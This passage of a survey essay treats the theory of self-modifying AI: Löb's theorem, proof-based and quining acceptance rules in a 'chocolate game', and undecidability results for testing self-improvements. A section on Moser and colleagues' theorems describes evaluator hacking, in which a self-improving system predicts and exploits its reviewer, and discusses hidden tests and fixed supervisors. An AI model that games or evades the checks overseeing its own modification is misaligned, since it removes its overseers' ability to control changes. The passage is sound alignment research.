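4. The agent knows that the later version does choose by calculation, and assumes that the result will fit with the best action now. So leaving the later version alone is at least as good as modifying it.

The agent needs to know the later version's method but not its choice. Step 3 is demanding, and Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. Suppose the agent can see that a particular later move is worth 7, but it values whatever its later self will pick at only 6.5, because that self might miscalculate. Forcing the known move then looks better by 0.5, so the agent modifies itself to make that move.

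*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a later note, relaxes this assumption. If the agent underestimates the value of its later choice by at most ε, then no self-modification looks better by more than ε, because the error enters the proof once and no later step enlarges it. In the chess example, ε is 0.5. The agent can come to trust itself fully only if the error shrinks towards zero for all possible modifications together as the agent learns.

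### Keeping the checker fixed

Researchers have disagreed from the start about whether the Löbian obstacle matters in practice. In an exchange on LessWrong, a critic with experience in program verification suggested a simpler design. A program could keep a fixed checker and accept a new routine for choosing actions only if it comes with a proof of safety. The program could propose routines that are easy to check. For example, it could divide all the states of the world into finitely many groups, list every move between groups that might be possible, and verify that none leads to harm. The checker would reject some safe routines because they have no proof, but the critic thought this a small loss.

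A MIRI researcher replied that this was where MIRI's work began. He explained that people believe the critic's design is safe because they assume that a routine with a safety proof is safe. The program would need the same assumption to approve a successor that works the same way, and Löb's theorem rules that out. This obstacle is separate from the problem of safe routines that lack proofs. The first program also couldn't examine its millionth descendant in detail, since that descendant might use principles the first program can't understand. The first program would need a general argument that safe programs build only safe programs.

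Whether the critic's design works depends on what the proofs have to cover. If each proof covers only what a routine does until the next change, the checker reads each new proof when it arrives and never has to judge proofs in advance, so the obstacle doesn't arise. In that case, every version is safe as long as the proof system proves only true statements and the checker stays in place. The program can't prove that all its versions will be safe, but the design doesn't require it to. The obstacle returns if each proof has to cover all the consequences of a change, including later changes that the checker will accept.

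Some actions are hard to judge by looking at one version of the program at a time. A lift travelling at full speed towards the top floor is safe only if the program in charge two seconds later applies the brakes. The designer could require every version to keep the lift slow enough for a fixed emergency brake to stop it. This makes each version safe by itself, but rules out faster designs that rely on a good successor. The program also can't replace its checker with a better one.

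Nik Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, reached a similar restriction through logic. He extended arithmetic with a predicate for "assertible", a weaker notion than "true". This lets a first agent endorse a particular judgement by a second agent that an action is permitted, but endorsing every judgement the second agent might make is much harder. Weaver therefore suggested that the second agent might only think and not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean restricting which parts of its source code it may rewrite.

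The critic on LessWrong also objected that human reasoning doesn't seem to run into Löb's theorem, so there may be other reliable ways of reasoning that avoid it. Every concrete example he knew from program verification suggested that the obstacle was unimportant. The MIRI researcher agreed that ordinary human reasoning avoids the theorem, but doubted that such reasoning could give enough confidence for a billion successive changes to one mind. He conceded that he couldn't describe a real self-rewriting AI that runs into the obstacle, because he couldn't describe any general AI that works in the real world.

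A commenter on Yudkowsky's announcement doubted the work's usefulness for a different reason. The commenter argued that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of future AI, so research on one of them would probably be irrelevant. In the post, Yudkowsky compares the problem to chess. Knowing how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power isn't enough to build a working chess computer, but someone who can't explain how to do even that doesn't understand the game well enough to build one. He acknowledges that the comparison may not apply to self-modifying AI.

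The idea of keeping something fixed came up again in the comments on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post in which Demski invited others to work on tiling. A commenter preferred research that accepts a "fixed meta level", meaning a learning algorithm that never changes but is general enough for the AI it produces to become very powerful. The commenter thought this would make it easier to argue that the AI would end up with desirable properties. Demski replied that he had lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem, since results about probabilities could be strong enough and needed solutions that were less suspicious. But he was more pessimistic than the commenter about fixing only the learning algorithm, because people who don't understand the programs it produces can't rule out that those programs contain agents with their own preferences about self-improvement.

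## Recognising an exact copy or proving that another program will do

A program avoids the Löbian obstacle if it accepts only successors whose text matches its own. It compares the two texts character by character and needs no proof about what the successor will do, but it never changes. A program that relies on proofs can change, but it must prove the right statement about its successor. One plausible choice of statement makes it accept every program. Vladimir Slepnev's forum post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017) compares rules of both kinds in a small game.

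### The chocolate game

Each program in the game has to answer one of two questions:

- Would you like some chocolate?
- Here is the source code of another program, Y. Do you accept Y as your successor?

Program X is a winner if it answers yes to chocolate, every program it accepts answers yes to chocolate, every program that those programs accept does too, and so on. Otherwise X is a loser, even if the first program that doesn't answer yes is in the thousandth generation.

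Chocolate stands for whatever the designer wants every later version to keep doing. The programs can consult an oracle that correctly determines whether Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers, proves a given statement. No real program can do this for every statement, but assuming an oracle removes the question of how long to search for a proof.

All the programs in the table answer yes to chocolate and differ only in when they accept Y. Slepnev's post gives the first five rules, and Wei Dai sent him the last one by email.

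| Rule | X accepts Y if | Does X accept itself? | Does X accept losers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse all | never | no | no |
| Same text | Y's text is identical to X's | yes | no |
| Proved winner | PA proves that Y is a winner | no | no |
| Conditional winner | PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner" | yes | yes |
| No faster loss | PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X | yes | no |
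| Narrower choice | PA proves that Y answers yes to chocolate and accepts only programs that X accepts | yes | no |

The table assumes that PA proves only true statements.

### Exact copies and proved winners

The refuse-all program wins, but it never has a successor. The same-text program obtains its own source, as a quine does, and accepts Y only if Y's source is identical, a method called quining acceptance. It wins because every later program in the chain is X again, but it rejects a copy of itself in which one variable has been renamed.

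A looser textual rule would be to check whether Y contains a particular string. Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, took part in a tournament between programs that read each other's source before deciding whether to cooperate. He recalls in the episode *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) that many entrants cooperated with any program containing a string that meant "I will cooperate with you". He doubts that this makes sense on reflection, but thinks such checks can be better than nothing when a program can't analyse the other one in depth. In the chocolate game the check would be unsound, because a program can contain the string and still refuse chocolate.

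The proved-winner rule accepts many different texts, including those of the refuse-all and same-text programs. It can't accept its own text, as James Payor explains in *working through a small tiling result* (2025). Let W(Y) stand for "Y is a winner" and □ for "PA proves".

1. X accepts Y exactly when □W(Y). So X is a winner exactly when □W(Y) → W(Y) holds for every Y, and PA can prove this equivalence.
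2. Suppose PA proved that X is a winner. It would then prove □W(Y) → W(Y) for every Y, including a program that always refuses chocolate.
3. By Löb's theorem, PA would prove that this program is a winner.
4. PA also proves that it is a loser, so PA would be inconsistent.

If PA is consistent, it therefore cannot prove that X is a winner, so X rejects itself. X can hand over to a same-text program, which then copies itself forever, but X can't pass on its own rule.

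### Why the conditional rule accepts everything

The conditional-winner rule lets X accept itself, because PA trivially proves "if X is a winner, then X is a winner". But Slepnev notes that the rule also makes X accept every loser, because of Löb's theorem.

1. By the definition of a winner, if X is a winner and accepts Y, then Y is a winner. PA can prove this.
2. X accepts Y exactly when □(W(X) → W(Y)). Step 1 therefore gives □(W(X) → W(Y)) → (W(X) → W(Y)).
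3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves W(X) → W(Y).
4. So X accepts Y.

The argument uses no facts about Y, so X accepts even a program that always refuses chocolate. This makes X a loser. The statement "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner" is still true, but only because X isn't a winner.

### Counting the steps to a loss

The no-faster-loss rule repairs the conditional rule by counting generations. A program loses within one step if it refuses chocolate. It loses within n + 1 steps if it refuses chocolate or accepts a program that loses within n steps. X accepts Y if PA proves that, for every n, Y loses within n steps only if X does.

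One reader took "steps" to mean computational steps and proposed a Y that runs X to the end and then refuses chocolate. Under Slepnev's definition, this Y loses within one step no matter how long it runs, so X rejects it.

The proof that X is a winner goes up one step at a time.

1. X answers yes to chocolate, so it can't lose within one step.
2. Suppose X can't lose within n steps, and let Y be any program that X accepts. PA has proved that Y can't lose within n steps if X can't. Since PA proves only true statements, Y can't lose within n steps.
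3. This holds for every Y that X accepts, so X can't lose within n + 1 steps.

Repeating steps 2 and 3 covers every n. The argument that defeated the conditional rule fails here. If X accepts Y and can't lose within n + 1 steps, it follows only that Y can't lose within n steps, whereas Löb's theorem would need the same number of steps in both places.

X also accepts rewritten versions of itself. Suppose X′ follows the same rule but has different variable names, so its condition refers to the text of X′ instead of the text of X. Let E be the statement that, for every n, X can lose within n steps exactly when X′ can. If PA proves E, then it proves an acceptance condition about X exactly when it proves the same condition about X′. The two programs then accept the same successors, so E is true. This argument can be formalised in PA, so PA proves □E → E, and by Löb's theorem it proves E. Each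 program therefore accepts the other. This is Löbian acceptance, in which Löb's theorem helps the designer.

### Two more rules that accept themselves

Dai's narrower-choice rule produces a winner for a different reason. X accepts the first successor, which accepts only programs that X would accept. X would therefore accept the second successor too, and so on along the chain, and every program that X accepts answers yes to chocolate.

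Slepnev reports finding a program that the no-faster-loss rule accepts and Dai's rejects, but he leaves it as a puzzle for readers. This pair of programs gives one answer:

- Z asks the oracle whether PA proves 0 = 1. It refuses chocolate if the oracle answers yes, and otherwise answers yes to chocolate. It accepts no successor.
- Y answers yes to chocolate. It runs Z on the chocolate question, accepts Z if the answer is yes, and accepts no other program.

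PA is consistent, so Z answers yes and is a winner. PA can't prove this, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so both rules reject Z. But PA can prove that Y is a winner, because Y accepts Z only after Z answers yes. The no-faster-loss rule therefore accepts Y, but Dai's rule rejects it because Y accepts a program that X doesn't accept.

Payor's solution changes the definition of success. He calls a program good if it answers yes to chocolate and PA proves that each program it accepts is good in the same sense. His X accepts Y if PA proves that Y is good. X is then good by definition, and PA can prove this, so X accepts itself. The definition can mention itself without being circular because it does so only inside "PA proves", where the diagonal lemma allows it. If PA proves only true statements, every good program is a winner.

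Payor notes that his rule still rejects a program that accepts successors after finding only a proof *that a proof exists* that they are good. He also sketches an argument that his rule accepts every program that PA can prove to be a winner. The program Y is a counterexample, because it accepts Z, which PA cannot prove good. Payor assumes that whenever a program accepts a successor, PA can prove that it does. This is true of ordinary programs, because PA can trace their finite runs, but Y's decision depends on the oracle's report that no proof exists.

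### The parallel with the Prisoner's Dilemma

Slepnev adapted his rules from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the relevant version, the players are programs that read each other's source first. Cooperating is like accepting a successor, because the result depends on what another program, perhaps equally complex, will do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, and FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it. If A is the statement that one FairBot cooperates and B is the statement that another does, their rule gives □A → B and □B → A. So □(A and B) → (A and B), and by Löb's theorem both cooperate, even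 if their texts differ. The theorem helps here because FairBots make the proved statement true by cooperating, whereas the conditional-winner program makes its statement true by becoming a loser. In *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, Slepnev argues that any good theory of cooperation between AIs will also be a theory of stable self-modification. A commenter there notes that an opponent can show fake source code, whereas a program that creates its own successor knows which code will run.

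### Copies built out of transistors

Five years earlier, commenters on Benja Fallenstein's post *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* (2012) had discussed whether quining acceptance could help a real self-modifying AI. The post describes a game that resembles the chocolate game. A player starts with one point, and in each round an opponent shows the player a program. The player can stop and keep the points, double them, or self-destruct and lose everything. After a doubling, the program just shown makes the next choice. The player should therefore double only if neither that program nor any that takes over after it will ever self-destruct.

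Fallenstein's own solution was an early form of the theory with the unspecified number κ. One commenter suggested the conditional-winner rule, which is to double if PA proves "if I am safe, then the new program is safe", but withdrew it after failing to show that a program following it would itself be safe.

Dai proposed a quining solution that works like his later narrower-choice rule. His program doubles if it finds a proof that the new program never self-destructs and that the new program doubles only where the current one would, given enough time to search for proofs. The current program needs its own text to state this condition, but it can accept programs with different text, such as faster versions of itself or versions that search longer for proofs.

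Another participant asked whether such a program would accept a version of itself that uses a weaker theory. Someone said yes, then retracted this when a third person pointed out that each version's condition refers to its own text. If the search has no limit, Löb's theorem supports the original answer. Let X use theory T, X′ use a weaker theory, and C be the statement "X accepts everything that X′ accepts".

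1. Suppose T proves C, and X′ accepts Y. The weaker theory has proved that Y is harmless and accepts only what X′ accepts, so T proves this too.
2. Together with C, this lets T prove that Y accepts only what X accepts. So X accepts Y.
3. T can follow steps 1 and 2, so it proves □C → C, where □ now means "T proves". By Löb's theorem, T proves C, and X accepts X′.

Fallenstein worried instead that a program designed to find a better successor might be limited by requiring that the successor never do anything the program itself wouldn't do. The program Y in the chocolate game shows that this can happen, because Dai's rule rejects Y only for accepting a harmless program that X can't verify.

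Yudkowsky objected that the quining approaches he and Herreshoff had tried treat modifying oneself differently from acting in the world. Suppose program p runs a warehouse robot and accepts any successor whose text is identical to its own. It can load a copy of p into its own memory without proving anything about the copy. But if it builds a second robot with a transistor circuit that does what p does, it must prove that the consequences are good, as it would for any other action, and the Löbian obstacle returns. Yudkowsky called this division an arbitrary "Cartesian boundary", with different standards of mathematical trust on either side. He later added that quining approaches might still be worth exploring.

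His objection also applies to the proof-based rules. In the chocolate game, successors are the subject of a separate question, so none of the rules covers building a machine. This gap can be dangerous if p judges ordinary actions less strictly than successors, because p could then build a robot that runs a program it would reject as its successor. The objection matters much less for a program that can edit its own file but cannot build or start another machine.

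A designer could partly close the gap by having p compare its text with the memory of any computer it builds. This works for a second robot of the same model but not for a hard-wired circuit, which has no text to compare. The program would need a proof that the circuit behaves like p, and it can find one for some circuits but not all.

Even a perfect copy may be a bad thing to build. Replacing p leaves one robot in the warehouse, but building a copy leaves two. If p enters an aisle whenever the aisle is empty, two robots running p may find the same aisle empty at the same moment, enter from opposite ends and collide.

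Dai's reply to Yudkowsky can handle this case. He suggested a version of updateless decision theory in which an agent chooses its whole policy at once, assuming that all its copies will follow it. An agent that evaluates "enter when the aisle is empty" this way takes both robots into account. It also doesn't have to prove from scratch that its copy will behave well, because it chooses the copy's policy along with its own.

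A participant answered that many systems can trust a successor whose exact strategy they know in advance, and that the hard case is a successor too capable to predict. This idea became the Vingean principle. Listing a successor's response to every combination of readings from 30 on-off sensors would take more than a billion entries.

Another participant denied that quining needs such a list. In their variant of Fallenstein's game, the opponent encrypts each program, and decrypting it takes longer in every round. Time limits rise too, so each program can decrypt the one it receives, but the first program can't predict what most of its successors will do. A program still plays safely if it decrypts the new program and accepts it only after proving that the two are equivalent. It can accept a successor without predicting its moves, but it can't accept one that makes better choices than its own.

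Slepnev tested the requirement of equal treatment directly in *A cheating approach to the tiling agents problem*. In each round, an agent has to answer a mathematical question and design its successor, using the same logic for both tasks. The question is always what some program returns, and the agent doesn't have time to run that program but can find a PA proof of the result. Slepnev's agent, A, works in three steps.

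1. A ignores the question at first. Using PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, it searches for a program B that would provably earn the highest score if every copy of A handed its work to B.
2. It finds a B that answers the question by searching for a PA proof and then names A as the successor.
3. It runs B. Later copies of A also ignore their input while choosing, so they choose the same B, and A can prove this in advance.

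The agent gets every answer right without knowing them beforehand. Slepnev still considers the solution a cheat, because A has found a roundabout way to quine. A could just as well delete the code that chooses B and appoint a B that copies itself.

A full reply to Yudkowsky would need a single test for judging editing a file, wiring a circuit and moving a box by their predicted consequences. The test would also have to allow the agent to approve successors that improve on it without predicting each of their actions. Slepnev concluded that the next version of the problem should require real self-improvement, but he did not know how to formalise that. One commenter suggested giving A the stronger axiom that everything PA proves is true, so that it could approve some changes to its own source. The commenter warned that this might work only if A can simulate every way its successor uses the new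 axiom, which could seriously limit how far the successors can improve.

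## Why no general test can pick the changes to keep

Each rule so far rejects some good changes or limits what a successor may do. A better rule might reject fewer good changes, but no procedure can decide correctly, for every program and every proposed change, whether to keep the change. The argument goes back to 1980s work on computer viruses, which are programs that copy themselves into other programs.

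### A virus that runs its own detector

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, imagined a detector D that correctly determines whether any program is a virus, that is, whether it infects other programs. He then sketched a program that runs D on itself. This program infects others exactly when D returns "not a virus", so D is wrong either way. Cohen's program refers to itself by name, and the recursion theorem guarantees that it can obtain the text it needs to run D on itself.

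Cohen used the same idea against procedures that decide whether two programs are equivalent. Some viruses insert random statements into each copy, so one virus can have a great many variants. He described a virus that evolves into one of two forms, P1 or P2, both of which run a supposed equivalence tester on the pair. If the tester finds them equivalent, P1 prints 1 and P2 prints 0. If it finds them different, neither prints anything and they behave alike.

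Cohen also pointed out that someone can write a detector for any particular virus. His example virus begins with the line 1234567, so a modified run command can refuse to start any file that begins with that line. An attacker who knows about the check can evade it by changing the line to 123456. Even a perfect detector of self-copying would not separate good programs from bad ones, because Cohen's definition of a virus includes a compiler that compiles a new version of itself. His journal article, *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), presents the theory alongside experiments with real viruses.

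### A candidate that contradicts the test

Moser and colleagues applied this argument to self-improvement. They again give a program a score of 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and a score of 0 otherwise. An acceptance test V reads the texts of p and q, always finishes, and either accepts or rejects the change. They prove (Theorem 1) that no such test is both sound and complete.

To prove it, take any test V and let p be a program that outputs 0 on input 0. Let q be the following program.

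1. Obtain own source q.
2. Run V on p and q.
3. If V accepts, output 0. If V rejects, output 1.

V always finishes, so q does too. If V accepts, q scores 0, which is no better than p, so V is not sound. If V rejects, q scores 1, so V has rejected an improvement and is not complete.

Each test has its own q. The table shows what happens with four tests.

| Acceptance test | Verdict on its q | Output of q | Fault |
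|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | accept | 0 | not sound |
| Reject everything | reject | 1 | not complete |
| Run p and the candidate for 1,000 steps each, and accept if only the candidate outputs 1 | reject | 1 | not complete |
| Accept if a sound proof system has a proof of at most 1,000 symbols that the candidate improves on p | reject | 1 | not complete |

The 1,000-step test rejects q because q cannot finish within 1,000 steps. If it did, the test would simulate q's whole run. But q runs the test and then produces an output, so its run would be longer than itself. The proof-based test rejects q because accepting it would make q output 0, and the sound system would then have proved something false. Any sound test must reject its own q for the same reason, and so misses a real improvement.

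The theorem also holds for more realistic scores, such as the success rate on a set of tasks, if the score depends only on what the program computes and some computable function scores higher than another. The program q then behaves like the worse function if V accepts it and like the better one if V rejects it. The first condition excludes scores for speed or code length. Without the second condition, no change would be an improvement, and a test that rejects everything would be sound and complete.

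### What the theorem adds to Rice's theorem

Once p is fixed, "improves on p" is a semantic property of q, so Rice's theorem already rules out a perfect test. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their Theorem 1 nearly restates this result. They argue that their proof also constructs a specific program on which the test fails, while Rice's theorem only establishes that no perfect test exists. But the usual proof of Rice's theorem from the recursion theorem constructs such a program too, so this adds little.

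They also interpret q as a model of evaluator hacking, in which the system that proposes changes learns to predict its reviewer and exploits it. The system might learn this by asking the reviewer about drafts or from past verdicts. The interpretation fits an unsound test, which accepts a bad q. It fits a sound test less well, because that test rejects q, which then turns out to be good. The designer loses an improvement, but the test has not accepted anything harmful.

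### Searching for one improvement

A designer could ask for a single improvement instead of a verdict on every candidate. Suppose a program g generates a possibly endless list of proposed changes to p. A searcher reads p and the text of g, then returns either one proposal from the list or "none". Any proposal it returns must be an improvement, and it may return "none" only if the list contains no improvement. Moser and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that no searcher that always finishes can meet these requirements for every list.

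The proof uses a list that begins with a program q and continues with endless copies of p, which again scores 0. The program q runs S on p and g, then outputs 0 if S returns q and 1 otherwise.

- If S returns q, then q scores 0 and is not an improvement.
- If S returns p or "none", then q scores 1 and S has missed the only improvement on the list.

According to Moser and colleagues, Theorem 2 goes beyond Rice's theorem, which does not address searches that can read the generator's code. However, Theorem 2 follows from Rice's theorem in a few lines. For any program q, we can write a generator that proposes q over and over, and give it to S. S must return q if q outputs 1 on input 0, and "none" otherwise. S would therefore decide whether any program outputs 1 on input 0, which is undecidable by Rice's theorem. Searching a list of candidates is no easier than testing a single candidate, because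 the list may contain only one.

The task is difficult because the searcher must be able to report that the list contains no improvement. If the list is guaranteed to contain one, the searcher can run the proposals in rotation, a few steps of each at a time, and will always finish by returning the first one that outputs 1.

The guarantee holds because a finite run is enough to show that a program outputs 1. It doesn't help if an improvement means a program that answers every input when p does not. Suppose the list contains only two programs, a and b. On input x, each runs S for x steps. If S has returned that same program by then, the program runs forever. Otherwise, it answers 0.

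If S returns a, a stops answering from some input onwards, while b answers every input. If S returns b, the reverse happens. If S never returns anything, both programs answer every input, and S has found neither.

### Random, hidden and changing tests

A test cannot escape this limit by flipping coins, even though q cannot compute the verdict in advance. Moser and colleagues show in Proposition 1 that no test V that finishes however the coins fall can accept every improvement with a probability of at least 2/3 and every other change with a probability of at most 1/3. If such a V flipped ten coins, for example, an ordinary program could run it on all 1,024 possible sequences of flips and accept the change if V accepts in at least half. V would accept an improvement in at least 683 sequences and any other change in at most 341, so the ordinary program would be a perfect test, which Theorem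 1 rules out.

The same method gives a program q that V judges wrongly at least half the time, so V does no better than guessing on it. The program works out which verdict V is more likely to give it, counting a tie as acceptance, and then behaves so that this verdict is wrong. If V accepts q with a probability of 0.7, for example, then q is bad and V is wrong 70 per cent of the time.

Hiding the test from whoever proposes changes makes q hard to construct, but q still exists. Moser and colleagues therefore regard secrecy as a defence against particular attackers, and one that weakens as verdicts and reviewers' comments leak. Secrecy may still be worthwhile, since an agent that can't work out the test can't write q on purpose.

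Some tests store information about earlier cases, so their results depend on what they have already processed. In any given state of its memory, such a test is equivalent to a test without memory, so it fails on some candidate. It may classify that candidate correctly in another state, but it then fails on a different one.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) shows why a program can't escape this limit by repeatedly improving its acceptance test. If a program computes every revision, the whole process of revising and testing can be written as one program. If that program always reaches a verdict, it is another test V, and the same limit applies. Starting with extra information from outside, such as a list of solved halting problems, doesn't remove the limit either, because the process still can't decide the halting problem for programs that have access to the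 same information.

A program can eventually reach the correct verdict on every pair p and q if it is allowed to change its verdict. It starts with "reject" and runs p and q side by side on input 0. It switches to "accept" if q outputs 1 before p does, and back to "reject" if p outputs 1 later, so the verdict changes at most twice. But while p is still running, the program can't determine whether an acceptance will last. It could adopt q and keep p in storage in case it has to switch back, although that would not undo any damage q had done in the meantime.

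Moser and colleagues' theorems do not cover a test that relies on a person's judgement, because such a test is not a computable procedure in their model. Moser and colleagues see this as a reason to base some decisions on judgements from outside the program, but the theorems give no reason to expect a person to judge every program correctly.

### Whether safety survives the next change

A designer who knows that the current program is safe may want to know only whether the next change will keep it safe. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, notes that a safety proof applies to particular source code, so each change requires a new proof. He suspects that proving safety is easier for slightly modified code than for entirely new code.

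*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that no algorithm can tell in advance whether a safety property will survive self-modification. Let P be a semantic property and m a computable editing rule that turns each program x into its successor m(x). The theorem has three conditions.

- If two programs compute the same function, so do their edited versions.
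- A program that never answers any input lacks P, and still lacks it after the edit.
- At least one program has P and loses it through the edit.

Under these conditions, no procedure can decide for every program x whether the edit leaves its status unchanged, meaning that x and m(x) both have P or both lack it. By the first condition, having a status that the edit leaves unchanged is itself a semantic property of x. The program that never answers has this property and the program that loses P does not, so the property is undecidable by Rice's theorem.

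The theorem is correct, but it does not imply Gumbau Mezquita's corollary that no algorithm can take a program known to have P and decide whether its successor will have P.

His own example contradicts this. In it, P is the property of being defined on every input, and the edit keeps the program's output on input 0 but makes it run forever on every other input. No successor has P, so for any program known to have P, a procedure that always prints "no" is correct.

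The theorem still holds for this example, but only because a program may lack P before the edit. No program has P after the edit, so a program's status is unchanged exactly when it lacked P before. Deciding whether the status is unchanged therefore amounts to deciding whether the program had P before the edit, which the corollary assumes is known.

### An edit with unpredictable effects

The corollary is true for a different edit. P is again the property of being defined on every input, and the edited program m(x) does the following on input y.

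1. Run x on the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on up to y.
2. If x outputs 1 on any of them, run forever.
3. Otherwise, output x's answer on y.

If x is defined on every input, m(x) gives the same answers as x until the first input on which x outputs 1. From that input onwards, m(x) runs forever. This edit meets all three of Gumbau Mezquita's conditions.

Now take any program h that needs no input, and let x be the program that runs h for y steps on input y. It outputs 1 if h has halted by then and 0 if it hasn't. This x is defined on every input, as anyone can see from its text, because it always stops after y steps of h. The outputs on inputs 0 to 5 might look like this:

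| Program h | Outputs of x | Outputs of m(x) |
|---|---|---|
| halts at step 3 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, then no answer |
| never halts | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

So m(x) is defined on every input exactly when h never halts. A procedure that could tell whether this edit preserves P in programs known to have P would solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists.

The edit adds only the same few lines to every program, but it can create a very hard problem. Suppose h searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Proving that x is defined on every input is trivial, but proving the same of m(x) would require proving Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unproven since 1742. Yampolskiy may be right about typical edits, but the size of an edit does not limit how hard it is to prove safety again.

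A procedure can find every case in which this edit destroys P by running x on one input after another until x outputs 1, but it can't confirm every case in which P survives. The designer needs that confirmation before allowing the edit.

### General programs and certified safety

The repaired result shows only that no single procedure gives the right answer for all programs under certain edits. A particular program may still come with a proof about its entire future. The result therefore does not support the stronger conclusion Gumbau Mezquita draws from his corollary, that a program can be certified to stay safe only once it has stopped changing what it computes. He calls such a program narrow, and infers that safety certification and general intelligence exclude each other.

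For example, let P be the same property as before, and consider an edit that first computes the program's answer on input 0. If that answer is 0, the edited program runs forever on every input. Otherwise, it adds 1 to each of the original program's answers. This edit meets all of Gumbau Mezquita's conditions, because it makes a program that always answers 0 lose P. But if the first program always answers 1, the next always answers 2, then 3, and so on. Each generation computes a new function, and a short proof by induction shows that all of them are defined on every input.

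A program that always computes the same function can also handle a wide range of tasks. For example, an interpreter can run any program supplied as input without changing the function it computes. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* describes an agent that stores more and more answers in a table and uses a slower general method for the rest. The agent computes the same function throughout, so by Gumbau Mezquita's definition it has stopped evolving, even though the range of questions it can answer quickly grows without limit.

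He also argues that a second AI could not solve the problem by supervising the first, because an adequate supervisor would have to be as general as the system it supervises, and so would need a supervisor of its own, and so on without end. His proof assumes that each supervisor also modifies itself. A fixed supervisor avoids this regress, and it need not be as capable as the program it supervises. For example, a simple proof checker can check proofs it could never have found, although it will reject safe changes that come without a proof.

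### Every test fails on some program

Every test fails on some program, but for any particular pair p and q, either "always accept" or "always reject" gives the right verdict. The difficulty is knowing which to use. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* notes that, for undecidable problems in general, a correct program may exist for each case, but choosing the right one each time requires the information that is missing.

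Designers can also repair a test after finding a case it gets wrong. Suppose V is sound and rejects its q. A designer who knows that V is sound can work out that q outputs 1 and write a new test that accepts q and otherwise follows V. The new test is right about q, because q contradicts V, not the new test. But the new test gets its own q wrong. These repairs can never be completed, because every test fails on infinitely many pairs, for the same reason that a proof system misses infinitely many improvements.

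None of this shows how often a test fails on changes anyone actually proposes. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans (2017) concludes that an impossible problem isn't necessarily hopeless, and that designers should redefine it and look for solutions that work well in practice.

One way to redefine the problem is to restrict the changes allowed. For example, renaming variables consistently preserves every semantic property, and adding 1 to every answer preserves whether a program is defined on every input. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that his theorem may not apply to a small, fixed set of permitted changes, but points out that such a restriction gives up some capacity for self-improvement.

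Restricting the programs can also make a test possible. In a language where every program halts, anyone can determine Moser and colleagues' score by running the program on input 0. The program q that contradicts this test can't be written in the language, because no program in it can interpret all the others. But the restriction has to suit the property being tested. The program x that runs h for y steps can be written in such a language, and no procedure can decide for every h whether x will ever output 1.

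### Machines that are guaranteed to halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose building AI systems from parts that designers have already proved safe, using only operations that preserve safety. This gives an infinite collection of safe programs without having to judge arbitrary ones. They also want every system to halt after a limited number of steps.

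An ordinary neural network meets this second requirement because it performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, for each input. Suppose the designers also have a judge, a program that determines whether an output is acceptable for a given input. If every input is L bits long, they can run the network on all 2^L inputs and use the judge to check each output.

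This would take far too long for most networks, so Melo and colleagues suggest a filter instead. The judge checks each output as the system produces it, and the filter replaces any output the judge rejects with one the judge is known to approve. This ensures that the system never gives a rejected output, whatever the network does.

A language model is guaranteed to halt if its software cuts it off after a fixed number of words, but an agent can still run forever by calling the model in a loop. Melo and colleagues therefore propose a counter for the whole system, or a final state that the system always reaches and can't leave.

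They claim that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable too, including alignment, by which they mean that the judge would approve every output. They stress that this makes alignment checkable but doesn't guarantee it. But halting alone doesn't make alignment decidable. The program x from the Goldbach example halts on every input, yet if the judge rejects the output 1, deciding whether x is aligned means deciding whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. Checking all 2^L inputs works because the program always halts and the inputs have a fixed length.

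When a self-modifying program outputs the text of its successor, the filter's judge has to decide whether the successor is good. The judge always finishes, so by Theorem 1 it can't be right about every successor. The filter can still check the successor's ordinary outputs one by one, but only if the successor keeps the filter, so the filter has to be part of the kernel.

Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues that restricting a system to finite machines does not remove the difficulty. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can list all the logical sentences that are true in every finite structure. The proof describes a program's run with a sentence that is true in some finite structure exactly when the program halts. So designers may be able to check any one finite machine, but no procedure can check a safety property across finite machines of every size.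 Gumbau Mezquita argues that a self-modifying system needs this wider guarantee because it may turn into any of these machines.

This objection applies only if the system can grow without limit. If every successor must fit in the same memory, there are only finitely many possible successors, each with finitely many states. A designer could then, in principle, check them all.

His other objection, that checking takes too much computation, still applies. He compares the task to chess, which is decidable in principle but has around 10^44 positions, too many for any computer to work through. Melo and colleagues accept that a decidable property may be impractical to check, and give 2^80 as an example of a tractable limit. Even that limit is optimistic for a complete check, because a computer examining a billion cases a second would need about 38 million years.

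## Relying on limited tests

A designer can get a correct test by having it check less. Such a test runs a limited number of candidates, each for a limited time, and judges only what happens within those limits. Most automatic testing of software already works this way. The designer gives up any improvement that appears only after the time limit, as well as the assurance that a series of accepted changes makes the program better.

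### A search that always finishes

Moser and colleagues replace their original score, for which no perfect test exists, with a limited one. A program now gets its point only if it outputs 1 on input 0 within T steps, which anyone can check by running it for that long.

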